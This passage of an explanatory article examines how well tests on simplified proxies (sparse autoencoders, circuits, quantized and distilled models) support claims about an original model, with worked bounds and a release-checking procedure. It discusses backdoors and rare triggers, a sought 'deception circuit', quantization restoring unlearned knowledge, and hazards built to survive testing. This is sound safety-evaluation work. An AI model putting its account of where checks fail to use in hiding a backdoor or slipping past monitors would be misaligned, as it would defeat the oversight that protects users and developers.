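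If some inputs become 10,000 times more common, the bound is 1,000%, which is no limit because a disagreement rate can't exceed 100%. To lower the bound to 1%, the tester would need about three million inputs with no disagreements. An input that never occurs in the test distribution, such as a picture from a new camera, makes w infinite, and no amount of testing on that distribution helps. The disagreement rate can rise by the full factor w if two models differ only when a rare trigger is present and an attacker always includes the trigger.

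A different bound works better when only a few inputs are new. Suppose the models disagree on 0.1% of inputs from the test distribution. If 98% of inputs come from that distribution and 2% come from anywhere else, the models disagree on at most 0.98 × 0.1% + 2%, or about 2.1%. That may be good enough for sorting photographs, but it gives little assurance if the 2% are requests from people trying to misuse the model, because the models could disagree on all of them.

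Testers can avoid the problem by sampling from the new distribution. They need to know what the new inputs will be, but they don't need human labels, because the original's answers are the reference.

### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derived a bound for a particular kind of proxy. They replaced a language model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them and left the later layers unchanged. They also allowed the proxy to use only those features that had been active on a set of calibration text. Their bound is

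R(original) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη.

R is a model's *risk*, its average loss in predicting the next token, in bits. The reconstruction gap ε is the average absolute difference in loss between the original and an autoencoder proxy that can use every feature. The last term covers features missing from the calibration set. η is the share of inputs that need such a feature, and Δ is the largest difference in loss possible on any input. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep Δ finite by mixing every prediction equally with a uniform guess.

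For layer 30 of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the proxy's risk was 6.21 bits and the gap was 0.92. Only 0.29% of inputs needed a missing feature, which adds 16.97 × 0.0029, or about 0.05. These three terms total 7.17 bits, and an allowance for sampling error raises the bound to 7.92. With an eighth of the calibration text, 24.7% of inputs needed a missing feature and the bound was 12.05.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use a lenient standard, counting a certificate as informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly, here 16.97 bits. The proxy's most likely next token matched the original's only 67% of the time at layer 30 and 36% at layer 20, yet even the layer 20 certificate passed with enough data.

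The researchers acknowledge that testing the original directly gives a much tighter limit of about 5.5 bits. The certificate is meant to check whether the sparse version retains enough information to support any bound on the original at all.

Average loss leaves out too much to be an adequate measure of safety. If the original behaved disastrously on one passage in a million, its average loss could change by at most 0.00002 bits. The loss also depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so two models can have the same loss while preferring different wrong tokens.

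The certificate applies to one distribution, which in their main tests was 32-token passages of English web text. When they replaced 15% of the tokens at random, the bound stayed below the guessing level, but it did not for sequences of purely random tokens. They measured the three terms separately on each kind of text, so a certificate computed on ordinary text does not apply to altered text.

### A guarantee that a circuit is stable

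*Certified Circuits* offers a guarantee about the search for a circuit. The researchers start with a set of pictures of one class, such as crocodiles. They delete each picture with a probability of 60%, search for a circuit using the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if they can be confident that the search selects it more than 95% of the time. With a deletion probability p and a threshold τ, the decision to keep a component then holds for any set of pictures within

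r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

edits of the first, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one picture. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit. Heavier deletion from larger sets extends it to as many as 59.

This makes the circuit depend less on which examples were sampled, but it takes about 2.4 times as long as an ordinary search. The guarantee covers only which components belong to the circuit, and does not limit how often the circuit and the original give different answers.

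That difference can be large under distribution shift. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a standard classifier got them wrong, the certified circuits averaged 94% accuracy, ordinary circuits 60% and the full network 7%. The certified circuits must therefore disagree with the network on at least 87% of those pictures, on average. Each circuit was built for one class and tested only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that always predicted its own class would score 100%. The circuits may well have captured what the network learned about each class, but anyone who used them to predict the network's mistakes on these pictures would miss nearly all of those mistakes.

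### Proving that two networks agree

Formal verification covers every input in a region, including untested ones. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes the usual problem as proving that, for every input that meets a condition P, the network's output meets a condition Q. To compare an original network with its simplified version, Q must apply to the outputs of both networks.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes two such conditions. On a given region, two networks are *ε-equivalent* if their outputs always differ by less than ε, and *Top-1 equivalent* if they always choose the same label. Teuber and colleagues proved that checking Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as the standard problem of verifying a single network, and no known method is fast in every case.

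Their tool saves work by tracking the difference between the networks from layer to layer. If the two networks have weights W₁ and W₂ at some layer, and the signals reaching it are x and y, then

W₁x − W₂y = (W₁ − W₂)y + W₁(x − y).

Both terms on the right are small if the two networks have similar weights and signals. Suppose the original computes 2x and the simplified version 1.9x, for x between 0 and 1. Bounding each output separately gives ranges of 0 to 2 and 0 to 1.9, which alone would allow the outputs to differ by up to 2. Tracking the difference directly gives 0.1x, which is at most 0.1. This method therefore suits light compression, and its advantage may shrink as the two sets of weights move apart.

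The tool proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases on pruned networks that classify handwritten digits, while the best general-purpose verifier proved it in 175. The general-purpose verifier was better at finding inputs where the outputs differed, doing so in 110 cases compared with the tool's 62. Each case covered small changes to one image.

Proving that two networks always choose the same label over a large region is usually impossible, because pruning nearly always changes some label. Teuber and colleagues therefore require matching labels only where the original's confidence is at least δ. At that confidence, the original's top score leads every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), or 4.6 points when δ is 99%, so a small disturbance to the scores can't change the label. For networks that classify particle jets at CERN, they proved 77 such guarantees, while the general verifier proved 18.

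Requiring confident predictions makes the proof possible, but it excludes inputs with small margins, where quantization changes the most answers. Distribution shift can make these inputs more common.

In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) relax the requirement in another way. They ask only that the two networks' outputs stay within ε of each other on at least a chosen share of a region. They tested collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, digit classifiers with up to four layers of 1,024 neurons, and a photograph classifier with five layers of 2,048. When they pruned 15% of the photograph classifier, they could vary 30 pixels by up to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and pruning changed the scores by no more than 0.12 for at least 99.99% of these variations. A change of that size can't alter the label if the original's top score leads by more than 0.24.

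Failing to prove that two networks are similar is weak evidence that they differ, because the bounds can be very loose. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the new method guarantees that outputs stay within the limit on 23.6% of inputs, compared with 13.9% for an older method. The lines that bound the difference are simple enough to solve directly, and doing so guarantees this for 77.8% of inputs.

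*Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2024) tests for a narrower relation, checking whether one network is right on every input in a region that another network gets right. If a compressed network passes this check against its original, it makes no new mistakes on those inputs. It may still correct the original's mistakes elsewhere in the region or give different wrong answers, so the check concerns accuracy more than fidelity.

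In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a circuit and its full network into one network with a shared input. They use a verifier to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input in a region. They can also prove that this holds for a range of replacement signals outside the circuit, which addresses the worry that a circuit seems to match the network only because of how researchers filled in the missing parts. They report that tiny changes to the input can break circuits found by ordinary sampling. According to *Certified Circuits*, their method is restricted to small models and image datasets because it relies on exact verifiers.

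The largest of these networks has about 10,000 neurons, far fewer than a modern language model. The regions also leave out inputs that matter for many questions about distribution shift. For example, a proof about every small change to one photograph does not cover a photograph of something else, or one of the same scene taken through a different lens.

### A hypothesis confirmed on the original

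An analyst who uses a proxy for a large language model has to rely on tests, and how much a test shows about the original model depends on which of the two it was run on.

Suppose a researcher studying a sparse replacement model suspects that the original refuses requests when a certain feature is active. The researcher then changes that feature in the original, and its refusals change as predicted. The conclusion holds, at least for the prompts tested, even if the sparse model is a poor copy, because the evidence comes from the original and the sparse model was only the source of the hypothesis. Lin and colleagues used this method when they traced a chess network's missed checkmate in a sparse version and then changed the features in the original.

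A simplified model can suggest many hypotheses about the original. A researcher who tests 100 false ones at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five to pass by chance. Any hypothesis that passes needs a second test on new prompts, preferably of a kind the researcher did not use to build the simplified model.

### A hazard found only in the proxy

If the simplified model itself will be released, a hazard in it is real whatever the original does. Otherwise, the next step is to run the same inputs on the original. If the hazard doesn't appear there, its value as evidence about the original depends on whether simplifying the model could have created it.

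A model trained to forget the Harry Potter novels could recite them again after its weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding adds no training data, so the knowledge came from the original model, whose own replies did not show it. When a simplified model has such detailed knowledge, that is strong evidence that the original has it too, and a reason to try to recover it from the original by other means, such as brief retraining.

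A change in how often a model refuses is much weaker evidence about the original. In Kaya's tests, rounding made one model more compliant with harmful requests and another less, and neither result revealed anything hidden in the originals. Distillation can also introduce a hazard that doesn't come from the teacher. When Budathoki and colleagues trained a Gemma student on harmless instructions, it became about as compliant with harmful requests without a teacher as with one.

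### No hazard found in the proxy

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, calls the general difficulty the *proxy fidelity problem*. Two networks can produce the same output by different internal steps, so the simplified model (the proxy) may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, or lack mechanisms that the original has. The survey's example is a search for a "deception circuit". If researchers find none in the proxy, they cannot conclude that the original has none.

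This seems right, and simple arithmetic shows how weak the evidence can be. If the original gives a harmful reply to some input, then either the proxy's reply is harmful too or the two replies get different labels. So

harm rate of original ≤ harm rate of proxy + rate of differing labels.

Kaya's 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to about 18.7% of requests, and its labels differed from the original's on 9.6%. The inequality adds these two rates to give an upper bound of 28.3% on the original's harm rate, which was actually 18.0%. For a rare hazard, the disagreement rate would be far larger than the hazard rate itself.

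Measuring the rate of differing labels also requires running the original on the same requests and judging its replies, which gives the original's harm rate directly. The inequality is therefore useful only when that rate is obtained another way, such as through a formal proof. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate has the same structure and the same weakness.

A clean proxy is still some evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the original has a backdoor. Suppose also that simplification keeps half of all backdoors and the test finds 40% of those it keeps. The test would then find only a fifth of the originals' backdoors. After a clean result, the chance of a backdoor falls to

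(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8.2%.

If simplification kept every backdoor, a clean result would lower it to 6.3%, so in this example a better test would help as much as a more faithful proxy. Researchers rarely know either number, but they could estimate both together by planting known hazards in copies of the original, simplifying each copy in the same way, and counting how many hazards the test finds. Hughes and colleagues' 800 backdoored language models would be a good place to start.

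Barez and colleagues suggest two ways to make proxies more trustworthy. One is *interchange intervention*, which makes the same internal swap in the proxy and the original and compares the results. For example, a proxy might add three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. Its intermediate sum is 3 for 1 + 2 + 3 and 9 for 4 + 5 + 6. Replacing the first intermediate sum with the second should make the proxy answer 9 + 3 = 12 in the first calculation. If the original works the same way, swapping the matching part of its internal state should also produce 12. Comparing only the final sums, 6 and 15, would not distinguish this method from one that adds the last two numbers first.

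Researchers can also train a proxy to pass these tests, but they should hold some swaps back, because passing the swaps used in training would be weak evidence. Even held-out swaps are a sample, so a proxy that passes them could still differ from the original on new kinds of input. The method checks the mechanisms in the proxy, so it may miss a mechanism that exists only in the original.

They also suggest finding a theoretical limit on how much the internal computation of the proxy and the original can differ when the proxy reconstructs the original to a given accuracy. This would be very useful, but reconstruction accuracy alone isn't enough to establish it, because Olah's toy example showed that a transcoder can fit its training data while computing the answer in a different way from the original. The limit would need a further assumption, for instance that the proxy also matches how the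 original responds to small changes in its input.

### A test of the original applied to its compressed release

Developers often reason in the opposite direction, testing the full-precision model and assuming that the results still apply to the quantized or distilled version they release. The inequality for harm rates applies in both directions, so this assumption is no safer than the previous one. In Kadadekar's study, one quantized model's refusal rate on harmful requests was 68 percentage points lower than its original's. Developers could not allow for a loss that large by setting a stricter pass mark for the original.

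Quantization seldom adds an ability, so a test of whether the original *can* do something dangerous probably gives a rough upper limit for the quantized version. This holds only if the testers measure the ability itself, for example with the model's refusals removed, and not just its willingness to use it. Unlearned models are the clear exception, because quantization can restore an ability that unlearning had removed. The limit is less certain for distilled students, which may start from a different base model and learn from additional data.

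The error is also easy to avoid. The developer has the compressed version and can repeat the test on the exact file to be released, using less compute than the first round did. Relying on this inference is much less excusable than studying a proxy for a model that is too complex to interpret directly.

### A checking procedure and its cost

Suppose a company has tested a chat model and wants to release a 4-bit version. It might first list ten kinds of input that matter, such as other languages, misspelled text, long conversations and disguised harmful requests. It would keep a few of these out of calibration and any retraining, as Liebenwein and colleagues advise. It should also decide beforehand how large a change in behavior it will accept on each.

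The main check is a paired test, with an 8-bit version as a baseline for ordinary flips. With 3,000 requests of each kind and three versions of the model, the company needs 90,000 replies. At 500 tokens each, the replies total 45 million tokens, which a server producing 2,000 tokens per second can generate in a little over six hours. Another model can label the replies, and people can check a sample of its labels.

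Chat models rarely agree on everything, so the company would mostly be looking for net shifts. If 10% of labels flip, 3,000 requests are enough to detect a net shift of about 2.8 × √(0.10/3,000), or 1.6 percentage points, using the formula from Zhuang and colleagues. If the labels for a behavior never differ on one kind of input, the 95% limit on disagreement is 0.1% for that kind. To be 95% confident in all ten limits at once, the company could use 99.5% confidence for each, which raises the limit to about 0.18%.

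Random sampling will miss rare disagreements, so the company should also search for them. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Repairing Deviated Outputs of Compressed Models*, did this for image classifiers. They changed each of 5,000 test images in ten small steps, each meant to make the original network more confident in its label and the compressed network less confident in that same label.

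One pruned ResNet-18 had exactly the same test accuracy as its original, 95.80%. Yet among the 50,000 altered images, the search found 1,959 on which the pruned network changed its answer and the original did not. It found 554 such images for a quantized ResNet-18 and 2,751 for a quantized DenseNet-121. The search targeted such disagreements, so these counts don't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. They do show that an attacker can find many disagreements even when the two networks have equal test accuracy.

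The search ran on a single consumer graphics card. It works by making small changes to pixels, so the company would need a different kind of search if the inputs were text.

Li, Pang and colleagues then retrained the compressed networks on the images they had found, using the original networks' predictions as labels, and removed almost all of those disagreements. The company would have to repeat the search on the retrained network, since fixing known disagreements may leave others or create new ones. Retraining also teaches the compressed network to repeat the original's mistakes, which is appropriate if it serves as a proxy for the original, but not always if it will be used as a product.

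Claims about internal mechanisms take more compute to support. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU-hours. Once a proxy exists, testing the hypotheses it suggests on the original should take comparatively little extra compute, so saving compute is a weak reason to skip that step.

A claim that the original has no hazard, based on finding none in the simplified model, is the hardest to support. The company could plant a different hazard in each of 20 copies of the original, simplify every copy and run its test on each simplified version. If the test found all 20 hazards, the company could be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of similar ones. The company would still have to argue that a real hazard would resemble the planted ones, and a hazard that someone had designed to survive testing might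 not resemble them.

The company should repeat the paired test for every new compressed file, even one in the same 4-bit format. If it uses a proxy to monitor the original after release, Barez and colleagues recommend tracking the monitor's performance on live data, since such tools can stop working without a visible error. A company that only wants to know how often the original misbehaves on these ten kinds of input can test the original directly, which takes 30,000 replies instead of 90,000.
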